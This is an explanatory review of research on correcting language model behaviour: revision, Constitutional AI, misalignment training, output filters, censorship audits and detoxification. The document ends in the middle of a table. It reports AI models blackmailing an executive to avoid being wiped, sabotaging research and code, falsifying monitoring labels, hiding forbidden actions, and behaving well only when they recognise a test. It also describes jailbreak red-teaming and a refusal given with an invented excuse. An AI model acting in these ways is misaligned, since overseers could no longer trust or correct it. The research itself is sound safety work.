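The method depends on the model detecting the fault, which can be harder in a polished draft. When Bell and colleagues used models they had trained on revised answers, the results sometimes got worse. They suggest that these models had learned to write drafts that looked right, for instance by mentioning the principles by name, so the faults were not revised.

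### Feedback from outside

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, identifies the quality of feedback as the main bottleneck and says that a critic that shares the writer's blind spots adds little. Models also tend to overlook errors in their own text that they would correct in someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) calls this the self-correction blind spot and puts it at 41.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. Models made more corrections when the continuation started with a word such as "But" or "However", so they had the ability but were not using it.

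User feedback can help models fix problems they miss when revising alone. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise replies that users had complained about in real conversations, with and without seeing the complaint. Gemini 3 Flash resolved the problem in 70 percent of cases without the complaint and 89 percent with it. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, the figures were 26 and 53 percent. These are rough estimates, because the automatic judge agreed only weakly with human reviewers on the real conversations.

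They therefore also planted errors in good answers. For example, they removed the condition from a command to delete inactive accounts from a database, so that it would delete every account. On these answers, where the judge agreed well with people, feedback raised the share of repaired errors from 86.3 to 95.6 percent for Gemini and from 42.7 to 77.9 percent for Qwen. These corrections changed the substance of finished answers, so they are counterexamples to the claim that late correction can change only the wording.

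Automatic evaluation can hide such improvements. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected real cases in which only the revision made with feedback had solved the problem, and used a stronger Gemini model to judge which version was better. It picked the version that solved the problem in 34 percent of the pairs written by Gemini 3 Flash and 54 percent of those written by Qwen. The researchers attribute this to a preference for general improvements in style. Training or selecting models with such a judge could therefore reward surface corrections over real ones.

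Even accurate feedback does not always correct a model's mistakes. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.7 and several Llama models up to ten attempts at questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer and often a full solution, explained the mistake without revealing the answer. Accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four attempts and then levelled off. On competition mathematics, even the best models stayed 15 to 25 percentage points below the accuracy they should have reached by using all the feedback.

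The researchers then examined the questions that Claude 3.7 still got wrong after ten attempts. They attributed 63 to 100 percent of these failures, depending on the test and the version of the model, to the model failing to incorporate clear and accurate feedback, and most of the rest to faults in the feedback. Some of this "resistance" may be inability, since a model can understand a correction and still fail to do the calculation. But on multiple-choice questions, the models often kept returning to the same one or two wrong options, which looks more like commitment to an answer despite correction.

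Jiang and colleagues found that a model's confidence in its first answer did not predict whether it would improve, which counts against overconfidence as an explanation for poor revisions. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, found two opposing tendencies in Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview. The models became more confident in an answer because they had chosen it, but they also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them. A model may therefore keep a wrong answer or drop a right one, so a change of answer after criticism does not by itself show that the model has corrected a mistake.

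To keep two Llama 4 models from repeating themselves, Jiang and colleagues had them produce 25 new answers in each round, with more randomness each time, and discarded any answer that the model had already tried. Accuracy improved on both multiple-choice and open questions but still fell short of what full use of the feedback would have achieved.

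## Training on revised answers and on reasons

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022 and later applied to its Claude models, uses revision to produce training data, because revision alone does not improve a model's next draft.

### From a revised draft to a first answer

Bai and colleagues started with an assistant that they had trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm. In one of their examples, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The procedure runs as follows:

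1. The assistant writes a draft. It recommends going when the store is busy and taking small items such as gum and batteries.
2. The researchers pick one of 16 written principles at random and ask the assistant to criticise its draft accordingly. It objects that the draft gives practical advice on committing a crime.
3. They ask for a revision. The assistant now advises against theft and mentions food banks and assistance programmes.
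4. They repeat the critique and revision with newly drawn principles until they have four revisions.
5. They remove the draft, the critiques and the instructions, so that a revised answer directly follows the user's question. They then fine-tune a pretrained model on these pairs, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.
6. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful request, and another language model picks the less harmful one according to a principle. These choices replace human judgements of harm in training a reward model, and reinforcement learning then proceeds as in RLHF. Researchers call this stage reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

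While revising, the assistant has its draft and the criticism in view, so the new answer comes from this distribution:

*P*(revision | request, draft, critique)

Fine-tuning raises a different probability:

*P*(revision | request)

Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of giving the answer about food banks when it revises a draft, but only a 2 percent chance of giving it as a first reply (the figures are invented). Training on many pairs of questions and revised answers raises the 2 percent towards 90. A correction that came too late for one draft then affects later replies from the start.

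Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model rather than the compliant assistant that wrote the drafts, so strictly speaking they replaced that assistant instead of correcting it.

In the last stage, the judging model indicates which option it prefers and how strongly. If it assigns option A a probability of 60 percent and option B a probability of 20 percent, the target for A is 60 / (60 + 20), or 75 percent. When the researchers had the judge reason in writing first, it usually named one option in its reasoning, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 100 percent. They got better results by keeping these targets between 40 and 60 percent. Without that limit, the trained model learned to give more extreme replies.

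### What the original experiments found

Bai and colleagues collected 182,831 harmful requests. People wrote 42,496 of them, and a model wrote the rest. The first revision of an answer almost always removed most of the harm. A preference model trained on human judgements scored each further revision higher for harmlessness and lower for helpfulness.

The later gains may have been mostly in tone. In the grocery example, the second critique described the first revision as perfect. The third recommended a stronger condemnation, and the fourth suggested that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, although no child was involved. The advice stayed the same. The researchers also warned that the preference model's scores become less reliable at high values.

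The researchers tested whether critiques were necessary by asking some models to revise their answers without one. Critiques made small models' revisions more harmless but made almost no difference for large models. Even the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques but still improved the answer. This fits the later finding that models can correct an answer without being able to say what was wrong. The researchers kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

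Crowdworkers then compared the finished models in conversation. The model fine-tuned on revisions was less harmful than the helpful-only assistant but more harmful than a model trained on human judgements of harm. After reinforcement learning from AI feedback, it was less harmful than both. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer a reasoned objection to an evasive reply, while the people who gave the older judgements had tended to reward evasion.

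These models behaved better with no critic present, so the training had done more than edit text. But the test conversations resembled those in training, so it is unclear how far the change extended. Models given too much reinforcement learning also used stock phrases, telling people who had asked about racism or terrorism things like "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

### A small model that could not stop saying goodbye

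In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) repeated the procedure with Llama 3 8B, which is less than a sixth the size of Anthropic's largest model. Zhang fine-tuned it on 10,000 revised answers, then trained it on 5,000 preference pairs judged by GPT-4o, using DPO instead of reinforcement learning.

The share of harmful requests that the model complied with fell from 71 to 42 percent. Zhang reports this as a 40 percent gain in harmlessness, measured relative to the starting rate. The model's average score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, fell by 9.8 percent, from 6.05 to 5.46. Zhang attributes the loss to refusals, but most of it came in the second turn, where the score fell from 5.28 to 4.28, compared with a fall from 6.84 to 6.63 in the first.

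Some replies also ended by wishing the user a great day over and over. Zhang describes this as model collapse, the degradation that can occur when models train on generated text, and suggests that the capacity for self-improvement emerges only in larger models. Results from a single model are weak evidence for a claim about model size. Zhang traced the problem to repeated emojis in the revised answers, so cleaner data might have prevented it.

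A less obvious problem is that training on preferences can teach a model to refuse with an excuse that has nothing to do with harm. In one of Zhang's preference pairs, a user had asked about history's most effective bank robbers. One answer declined on the grounds that the question would take an immense amount of research, and the other explained that bank robbery is a serious crime with severe consequences. GPT-4o preferred the first answer.

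Larger models pick up accidental habits too. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes an attempt to teach Gemini 3 Flash to ask for clarification when a request is vague. Each training example was reasonable, but the model began asking for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?".

The same team tested whether good behaviour depended on such habits. Training on advice about difficult situations had made Gemini, in the role of a therapist, less likely to confirm a client's delusions. Many of the training answers opened by validating the user's feelings. When the researchers removed those answers and trained again, the share of the model's replies that opened this way fell from 26 to 20 percent, and the model resisted delusions about as well as before. The phrases and the better judgement seem at least partly separable, although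 most of the habit remained.

### Practising for the test

The most detailed evidence on whether such training changes a disposition comes from Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tried to correct agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an agent does something seriously unethical to protect itself or its goal. In one fictional test, a model handling a company's email learns that a man called Kyle is about to wipe the model and that he is having an affair. Some models use the affair to blackmail him. Two other tests give the model chances to sabotage research and to frame someone for a crime.

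Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of these tests on average. The researchers first tried training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well. They then improved the examples by instructing the model that wrote them to think carefully about rules, honesty and human authority. They deleted these instructions before training. The AI behaved well in both sets of examples, but in the second it was more likely to discuss its ethical reasons.

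In their most efficient dataset, the user faces the dilemma instead. In one example, a security architect for a power grid is tired of waiting for human approval during cyberattacks and asks how much of the network the automated defences should be allowed to disrupt. Claude declines to name a threshold, asks what caused an earlier automated blackout, and suggests letting the system act alone only where its actions are easy to reverse.

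| Added training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good conduct | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, more ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same kind of data, larger set | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely copied the test, even though the advice contained no blackmail by an AI and no tool use. It also did better on a separate automated audit of many kinds of misbehaviour, whereas training on the near-copies did not improve results on held-out audits.

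Anthropic had trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on dilemmas similar to the tests. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that when researchers steered Sonnet 4.5's activations to suppress its awareness of being tested, its rate of misbehaviour rose from 0 to about 8 percent. Steering can disturb a model in other ways, but the result suggests that part of the perfect score came from the model recognising the test. Training on a test is riskier than an ordinary surface correction because it can hide a fault from the people looking for it.

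Most of the benefit of the advice data came from late revision. Claude wrote an initial answer to each request, and a fresh copy of Claude then rewrote it using the relevant part of the constitution. When the researchers trained on the answers without this rewrite, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent, compared with about 1 percent with it.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in the training data matter more than the actions. Their comparisons support this but don't isolate the effect of the reasons, because rewriting the answers may also have made them more cautious or more candid. A cleaner experiment would keep the wording of each recommendation and remove or scramble only the explanation.

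### Documents and stories

They also tried teaching the constitution before any chat training. They trained a base model on stories about admirable AIs and on synthetic documents about the constitution, written in the style of blog posts, papers and podcast transcripts, then gave it a short round of ordinary chat training. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 percent without the documents to 19 percent with them. The 65 percent rate is so much higher than 22 percent because this experiment used a different model and counted only blackmail.

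Many of the stories showed an AI handling a difficult conversation while a narrator described its thoughts, and none were about blackmail. Adding about 12,000 of these stories to the documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological detail mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have had the same effect.

Models that could recall more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less, so they had not simply memorised it. But a model can know how it is meant to behave and still behave differently. At Google DeepMind, the first versions of Gemini trained on documents could list the desired traits without reliably showing them in conversation. Claude models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, and this gap persisted even in Opus 4.5.

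In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show most clearly that reasons can change what a model learns from the same examples. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the same chats, which expressed cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Before that, they had trained one copy on documents that explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American culture. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

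Neither the chats nor the documents alone can explain the difference. Both copies were trained on the same chats, and copies trained on the documents without the cheese training showed the values less strongly. The combination also reduced serious misbehavior in agentic tests. Training on documents about self-preservation and on short, well-behaved conversations cut the rate of misbehavior from 68 to 5 percent for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 percent for Qwen3-32B. Training on conversations that included written reasoning, but without the documents, left the rates at 48 and 14 percent, respectively.

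In all these experiments the training came after pretraining, and the models then left Kyle and others like him alone, even though nobody was reading or editing their output. This rules out a surface correction in the tested situations. Starting from a base model may have helped. Google DeepMind got poor results for weeks when training on documents, and suspects that adding them to a model with chat training damaged its basic skills. But the advice data worked on Claude Sonnet 4, which had already completed post-training.

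### "Often generalizes poorly"

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, another Anthropic researcher gave a less encouraging account. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed that training can carry over to very different situations, but they found the right data only after trying versions that barely helped. Lindsey describes the poor generalisation that often occurs, and the test-like dilemmas that failed to improve the audits are an example of it. Both accounts come from a company that had strong practical reasons to look for such failures.

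A low rate on three tests also doesn't rule out misbehavior elsewhere. In July 2026, Anthropic presented case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels meant for monitoring AI and coached whistleblowers. Lindsey mentions cyberattacks by Claude and other systems on real people and computers, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. These cases show that training left gaps, but they don't show how much worse the models would have been without it.

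Training against a specific measured failure sometimes improves behavior beyond that measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods against ten faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also improved results in multi-turn audits and on a benchmark the agents had not used, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents had to improve several benchmarks at once, which may have ruled out methods that only fitted one test.

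### A changed disposition or more covered situations

A model may do well on unfamiliar tests for either of two reasons. It may have acquired a general tendency, such as respect for legitimate decisions that go against it, or its training may have covered enough kinds of situation that most new ones resemble something it has practised. The difference is partly one of degree, but the two explanations lead to different predictions about situations unlike anything in training.

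The existing experiments support both. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original blackmail to a gap in Claude's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. They argue that in unfamiliar settings the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs in fiction. Consistent with this, Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Adding tool descriptions to old training conversations, where the tools were of no use, made misbehaviour fall faster during reinforcement learning. If the model had learned a principle from the original conversations, it should not have needed the tool descriptions.

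Li and colleagues compared explanations with coverage more directly. They wrote three versions of a document with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another also explained the values behind them, and the third, about as long as the second, split the rules into many detailed subrules. Explanations and subrules both reduced misbehaviour, but explanations did more to stop models from twisting their own safety rules to justify harm. In Qwen2.5, the rate of such reasoning fell from 20 percent to 2 percent with explanations and 12 percent with subrules. In Qwen3, it fell from 6 percent to 0 with explanations and 2 percent with subrules. But with enough training conversations, up to 80,000, Qwen3 misbehaved almost as rarely without any documents, so the final score on these tests isn't enough to tell whether a model learned from the documents or from conversations alone.

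Extending the cheese study to conduct that matters could separate the explanations. Researchers would write two sets of reasons that support the same action in every training example but opposite actions in a new kind of case. For example, an AI might leave an executive's secret alone out of respect for privacy or out of deference to its superiors. If the secret were that a superior was poisoning a river, the two reasons would support different actions. Models trained on different sets should act differently in the new cases if they had absorbed the reasons, and alike if they had only learned to handle familiar cases. The river case would also expose a model that had learned to avoid anything resembling blackmail, including legitimate reports of wrongdoing.

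Researchers could also look for a shared internal cause. If steering a model's activations along one direction changed its behavior in cases of blackmail, flattery and fraud alike, and training had shifted the model along that direction, a common disposition would be the more likely explanation. If each behavior had its own direction, that would suggest the model had learned each case separately.

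Another test is whether the change survives training unrelated to ethics. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but the tasks they chose rewarded harmless behaviour, which would be expected to preserve those benefits. A harder test would reward the model for completing tasks, as a growing share of training now does.

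## Filters that block finished output

Unlike training on revised answers, an output filter changes only what reaches the reader, so the model will go on writing replies similar to the ones the filter blocks. The correction seems purely superficial, though how much that matters depends on how the blocked reply would have caused harm.

### When each kind of filter acts

The simplest filter checks the answer once it is complete. The service can hold the answer back until the check is done, which makes the user wait. Alternatively, it can display the answer as the model writes and withdraw it if it fails the check, but the user may have read it by then.

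A streaming filter scores the reply after every token. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one built for Anthropic's models. The researchers listed what the models may help with, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and what they may not, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote examples of both kinds, and the researchers trained the filter on them. The filter estimates from the text so far whether the whole reply will be harmful, and the program stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold. A second classifier reads the user's prompt before the model answers, so blocking a request there is not a late correction.

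Filtering a reply as it streams only works if the rest of the software stops the output in time. During one test, an implementation error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had correctly flagged a reply, and text they had already read could not be taken back.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, added a probe that reads the model's activations while it writes. The model has already computed these activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. They estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The studies of reasoning models found that probes can sometimes detect a decision before it appears in the text, so this kind of filter may also react earlier.

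Training such a probe is awkward because the labels apply to whole conversations. Suppose two conversations begin identically and only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50 percent chance of harm throughout the shared opening, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time and gave each position *t* this weight in the loss:

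*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(*z*ₛ/τ)

Here *z*ₜ is the averaged score, which is positive when the probe leans towards "harmful", and τ is a constant, set to 1. The sum runs over all positions *s*. If the scores at three points in a harmful conversation are −4, −4 and 3 (invented figures), the weights are about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998, so treating the opening as harmless adds almost nothing to the probe's loss. In a harmless conversation, the same formula puts nearly all the weight on a confident false alarm, which suits a streaming filter because one false alarm ends the reply.

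In the finished system, the probe screens all traffic. When its score is high enough, a separate classifier reads the question and the reply together, and the system combines the two scores. During a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5 percent to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05 percent for refusal.

### What Anthropic's filters blocked and what they cost

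Sharma and colleagues tested their filters on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training. Anthropic reports that 86 percent of the jailbreaks succeeded without the filters and 4.4 percent succeeded with them. The filters also made the system refuse an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary traffic and use 23.7 percent more computing. These results cover the prompt and output filters together, so they don't show how much of the protection came from stopping replies that had already begun.

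Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs by paying people to attack them. They counted a serious failure when a single attack method drew reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons of mass destruction. The table shows how much computing each design needs relative to the first-generation design.

| Design | Serious failures | Attempts | Failures per million | Computing cost | Traffic refused |
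|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one if needed | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier if needed | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The last design clearly saves a lot of computing. Anthropic estimates that it adds only about 1 percent to the computing needed to run a model. The improvement in protection is less certain, because one failure in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 28 per million, which is worse than the first-generation result.

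The size of the fall in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes an 87 percent drop, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent. But the first-generation system in this experiment refused only 0.073 percent of traffic, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

An average over all traffic also does not show which users are refused most. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its filter caught almost every question about biology and sent it to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a retrained filter later cut these diversions by about 85 percent in the company's tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so professional biologists could not yet rely on Fable 5 for their research. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*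 (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between models said such interventions were one reason his users wanted to depend less on Claude.

### A filter that knew what the recipient was allowed to learn

Whether to share personal information depends on who will read it. A clinic may need a patient's appointment date, but a landlord has no legitimate reason to know it. In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied DPO, tested a filter that had information about who would read the output.

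The MemJoin benchmark contains 288 invented cases in which an assistant remembers earlier conversations with a user. In each case, the user's secret can be worked out only by combining several conversations. In one, the combined memories show that the user has a rent arrears repayment plan at a particular neighbourhood centre, with a payment due on a particular date. The user then asks for a message to a letting desk about changing a payment date. The message doesn't need any of these details. An answer counts as a full disclosure if it links the user to the service, the place and the date.

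Qwen3.5-9B wrote three answers to each case with each of six memory systems, and GPT-5.6 Terra filtered them. The filter's input contained the task, the recipient, and the kinds of information the recipient could and could not receive, but not the secret itself. The filter could keep an answer, delete exact passages, or replace the answer with a refusal if nothing useful remained.

Of the 288 tasks, 204 only required the answer to include certain content, and the other 84 also required it to leave out unrelated personal details. The table combines the results for all six memory systems.

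| Measure | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Full disclosures, out of 5,184 answers | 546 | 5 |
| Refusals on content tasks | 10.4% | 13.3% |
| Content tasks completed | 13.6% | 12.0% |
| Tasks with a privacy requirement completed | 21.4% | 54.8% |

The filter removed about 99 percent of the full disclosures, but it increased refusals on content tasks by nearly three percentage points. The small fall in completed content tasks is within the range expected by chance, but the model completed so few to begin with that the experiment could easily have missed some damage. GPT-5.6 Terra was also one of the three judges that graded the answers, although a disclosure counted only if two judges agreed on its elements.

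Intervening earlier did not work better in this experiment. When Yang and colleagues gave the model stricter privacy instructions before it answered, the share of cases with repeated disclosures fell only from 13.9 to 13.2 percent with one memory system, A-Mem. With another, MemGPT, it fell from 11.1 to 5.9 percent, but refusals rose from 10.0 to 18.8 percent. Masking personal details in the memories eliminated full disclosures with both systems, but the model then completed at most 3.9 percent of the content tasks.

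The comparison gives the filter an advantage, because the instructions were general while the filter had information about what each recipient was allowed to learn. Its success may be due more to that information than to its position at the end of the process. Still, the filter worked even though it acted on finished text.

### What disappeared from DeepSeek's answers

Filters can also remove text that readers have good reason to want. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, offers an unusual chance to look for this because users can see its chain of thought as well as its answer.

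For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) sent 646 prompts to DeepSeek's R1 model through its API in February and March 2025. Each prompt asked in Chinese for a comment on a topic on which Chinese authorities had censored at least one article. For comparison, the researchers added 20 topics unrelated to China, such as the Maui wildfires.

Twelve of the sensitive prompts produced neither reasoning nor an answer. For another 72, or 11.1 percent, the reasoning contained at least one keyword from the prompt but the answer contained none. Most of these prompts concerned criticism of the Chinese government or its leaders, or calls for collective action. Suppression was most common in prompts about legal institutions, politics and historical events, and the researchers found none in prompts about technology or the environment.

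Matching keywords is a rough way to measure suppression. It misses evasive answers that repeat a word from the prompt, and it flags good answers that use synonyms. None of the 20 comparison prompts showed the mismatch, but if their underlying rate were also 11 percent, a sample that small would still show none about one time in ten. However, answers to the sensitive prompts retained a significantly smaller share of the keywords overall.

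To find out what kind of content was missing, Qiu and colleagues gave R1's reasoning to a second model, DeepSeek-V3, treated its reply as the answer R1 should have given, and flagged differences between the two models' answers. On topics about particular events, R1 used the word "oversight" less often than V3 in 18 cases and more often in 5. The figures for "media" were 25 and 6. "Transparency" and "fact" were among the words that often appeared only in V3's version. On broader topics, R1 mentioned "government" less often than V3 and "innovation" more often.

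The researchers interpreted this as a mixture of suppression and state propaganda. But V3 received the reasoning as a new prompt, so it may have reviewed the text instead of answering the original question. The words most often missing from R1's answers included "review", "objective", "dimension" and "suggestion", which are common in reviews. The loss of "oversight" and "transparency" is stronger evidence of suppression, though V3 comes from the same company and may have omitted some sensitive content itself. Comparing several answers from R1 would also have shown how much its wording varies by chance.

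### Suppression in the weights or in the service

The audit could not show what happened between R1's reasoning and its answer. Four of the twelve blocked prompts returned an error reading "Content Exists Risk", which points to a filter in the online service. The other eight returned nothing, probably for the same reason. The 72 mismatches are ambiguous, because a filter could have replaced the answer, or the model could have learned to reason about a topic and then avoid it in its answer.

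Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* by studying downloadable models. One was DeepSeek-R1-70B, a version of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B that DeepSeek had trained further for reasoning. It refused to discuss subjects such as protests, Taiwan and the Chinese political system, while the original Llama did not. DeepSeek's online filter had no part in these refusals, so they must come from the changed weights. The study cannot establish whether DeepSeek intended the refusals or whether they spread from other training data.

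In a balanced set of refusals and other replies, the model left its reasoning section empty in 96 percent of the refusals. It opened the section, closed it at once, and then declined to answer. But only 60 percent of the replies with empty reasoning were refusals, which implies that about 64 percent of the other replies had empty reasoning too. Some of those were short answers to harmless questions, and others were longer statements of the Chinese Communist Party's official position.

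When Rager and colleagues forced the model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, it refused only three. Empty reasoning therefore rarely causes a refusal, although it usually accompanies one. The model may already be set to refuse when it closes its reasoning section. Anyone hoping to correct that decision by reading the chain of thought has no text to read.

A second model provides further evidence that the suppression is in the weights. The American company Perplexity had trained DeepSeek-R1-70B to answer politically sensitive questions and released the result as "decensored". The full version answered them, but Rager and colleagues found that a compressed version, which stores each weight less precisely to save computation, refused to discuss ten groups of topics that the full version discussed. Asked about Tiananmen Square in 1989, the compressed version again ended its reasoning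 immediately and apologised.

Nobody had added a filter or new training data, so Perplexity's correction must have left the old refusals easy to restore with small changes to the weights. The effects of preference training on toxicity are similarly easy to reverse. The problem affected customers because Perplexity had tested the full version but was serving the compressed one. It had fixed this by April 2025.

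The two studies used different models, so the second can't explain the 72 mismatches in the first. But R1's weights are public, so researchers could run them on the same 646 prompts without DeepSeek's service. Mismatches that disappeared would point to the service, and those that remained would come from the model.

### Harm in the text and harm in the action

Instructions for making a weapon do harm only if someone receives them, so if a filter blocks the whole reply before anyone sees it, the outcome for that reply is as good as a refusal. The same is true of a private fact in a message that never leaves the system. Blocking is a full remedy in these cases, even though the model made the wrong decision and would make it again.

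Blocking an agent's text does not undo actions the agent has already taken. For example, if an agent deletes a company's database and then writes a report about it, a filter can block the report but cannot restore the data.

Agents also act by writing text, such as a command that another program will run or an email that it will send. A filter that checks a deletion command before it runs can prevent the deletion, and one that stops a blackmail message before it is sent protects the intended victim from that message. Filtering finished output can therefore still be early enough if it happens before the output takes effect.

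Blocking an output, even in time, does not change the model's disposition to produce it. For example, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has safeguards that send certain risky requests elsewhere, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic tested Mythos 5 for misaligned behaviour such as deception and cooperation with misuse, and said Fable 5 would be similarly aligned because the model was the same. The safeguards made Fable 5 safer to offer to the public without making the model better behaved.

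A simple calculation shows when this matters:

harmful replies delivered = *n* × *d* × *m*

The number of harmful replies that reach users is *n* × *d* × *m*, where *n* is the number of risky requests, *d* is the share to which the model writes a harmful reply, and *m* is the share of those replies that the filter misses. In an invented example, a model receives a million risky requests and writes a harmful reply to 1 percent of them, and the filter misses 5 percent of those replies, so users receive 500. Training that cuts *d* to 0.1 percent reduces this to 50, if the filter still misses 5 percent. Without the filter, users would receive 10,000 harmful replies from the original model and 1,000 from the retrained one.

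A perfect filter would make the model's disposition irrelevant to this kind of harm, but only where the filter runs. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the filters were off for eleven months. Any protection in those chats had to come from the model's training or other safeguards.

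## Rewriting toxic messages and training data

A filter that blocks a toxic message also removes anything useful in it. Rewriting keeps the message, whether written by a person or a model, but changes its wording. Some developers also rewrite text before training a model on it.

### Masking and refilling

*Detoxifying Text with MARCO* (Hallinan, Liu and colleagues, 2022) defines detoxification as rewriting a text to be less toxic while preserving its non-toxic meaning. Its method, MaRCo, uses three copies of BART, a language model trained to fill gaps in text. The researchers left one copy, the base model, unchanged. They trained the second, the expert, on a million non-toxic online comments and the third, the anti-expert, on 100,000 toxic ones.

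One of their examples is "You'll be fine! Just talk like a white person". MaRCo processes it as follows:

1. It hides one token at a time and has the expert and the anti-expert predict what belongs in the gap.
2. It measures how far the two predictions differ at each position *i*, using the KL divergence in both directions: *d*ᵢ = ½ KL(*P*⁺ ‖ *P*⁻) + ½ KL(*P*⁻ ‖ *P*⁺). *P*⁺ is the expert's prediction and *P*⁻ the anti-expert's.
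3. It divides each *d*ᵢ by the sentence's average and masks every token whose result is above a threshold. Here it masks "white".
4. It writes the sentence again, token by token. The base model reads the original and tends to copy it, while the expert and the anti-expert read the masked version. The score of each possible token is *z* + α₁*z*⁺ − α₂*z*⁻, where the three *z* values are the scores from the base model, the expert and the anti-expert, and the constants α₁ and α₂ set how much the last two count.

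The table uses invented scores and sets both constants to 1.

| Candidate | Base model | Expert | Anti-expert | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| white | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| good | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

If these were the only candidates, the base model alone would choose "white" 88 percent of the time, and the combination would choose "good" just as often. Where the expert and the anti-expert agree, their scores cancel out and the base model copies the original word.

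MaRCo's actual rewrite, "Just talk like a good person", no longer mentions race. But it still tells the listener to speak differently, and now implies that good people don't talk the way the listener does.

### What the usual scores miss

Researchers usually score a rewrite on toxicity, similarity to the original and fluency. Hallinan and colleagues measured toxicity with an automatic classifier and similarity with BERTScore, which compares a language model's representations of the two texts. They measured fluency with perplexity, which is lower when another model can predict the text more easily. On 298 real remarks that insulted a group, often indirectly, their method, MaRCo, cut the average toxicity score from 0.272 to 0.141, with a similarity of 0.954. Perplexity fell from 70.2 to 39.1, so the rewrites scored as more fluent than the originals.

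The similarity score compares the rewrite with the whole original, including the toxic part, so a system can score higher by leaving an insult in place. CondBERT, an older system, scored slightly higher than MaRCo on similarity (0.964) and left a racist joke about picking cotton unchanged. MaRCo removed the reference to cotton. It also changed a complaint about "so many black people around" to one about "so many people around", which makes it a complaint about crowds instead of race. Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge that toxic and non-toxic meaning are hard to separate.

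### A wish to spit on someone's family

Some messages have almost no content that can be separated from their toxicity. In *GPT-DETOX*, Pesaranghader, Verma and Bharadwaj (2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on offensive Reddit comments, including "i wish i could spit my unvaccinated saliva on you and your family." The table shows the result.

| Rewriter | Rewrite |
|---|---|
| Human expert | "i wish i could weaponize my unvaccinated saliva" |
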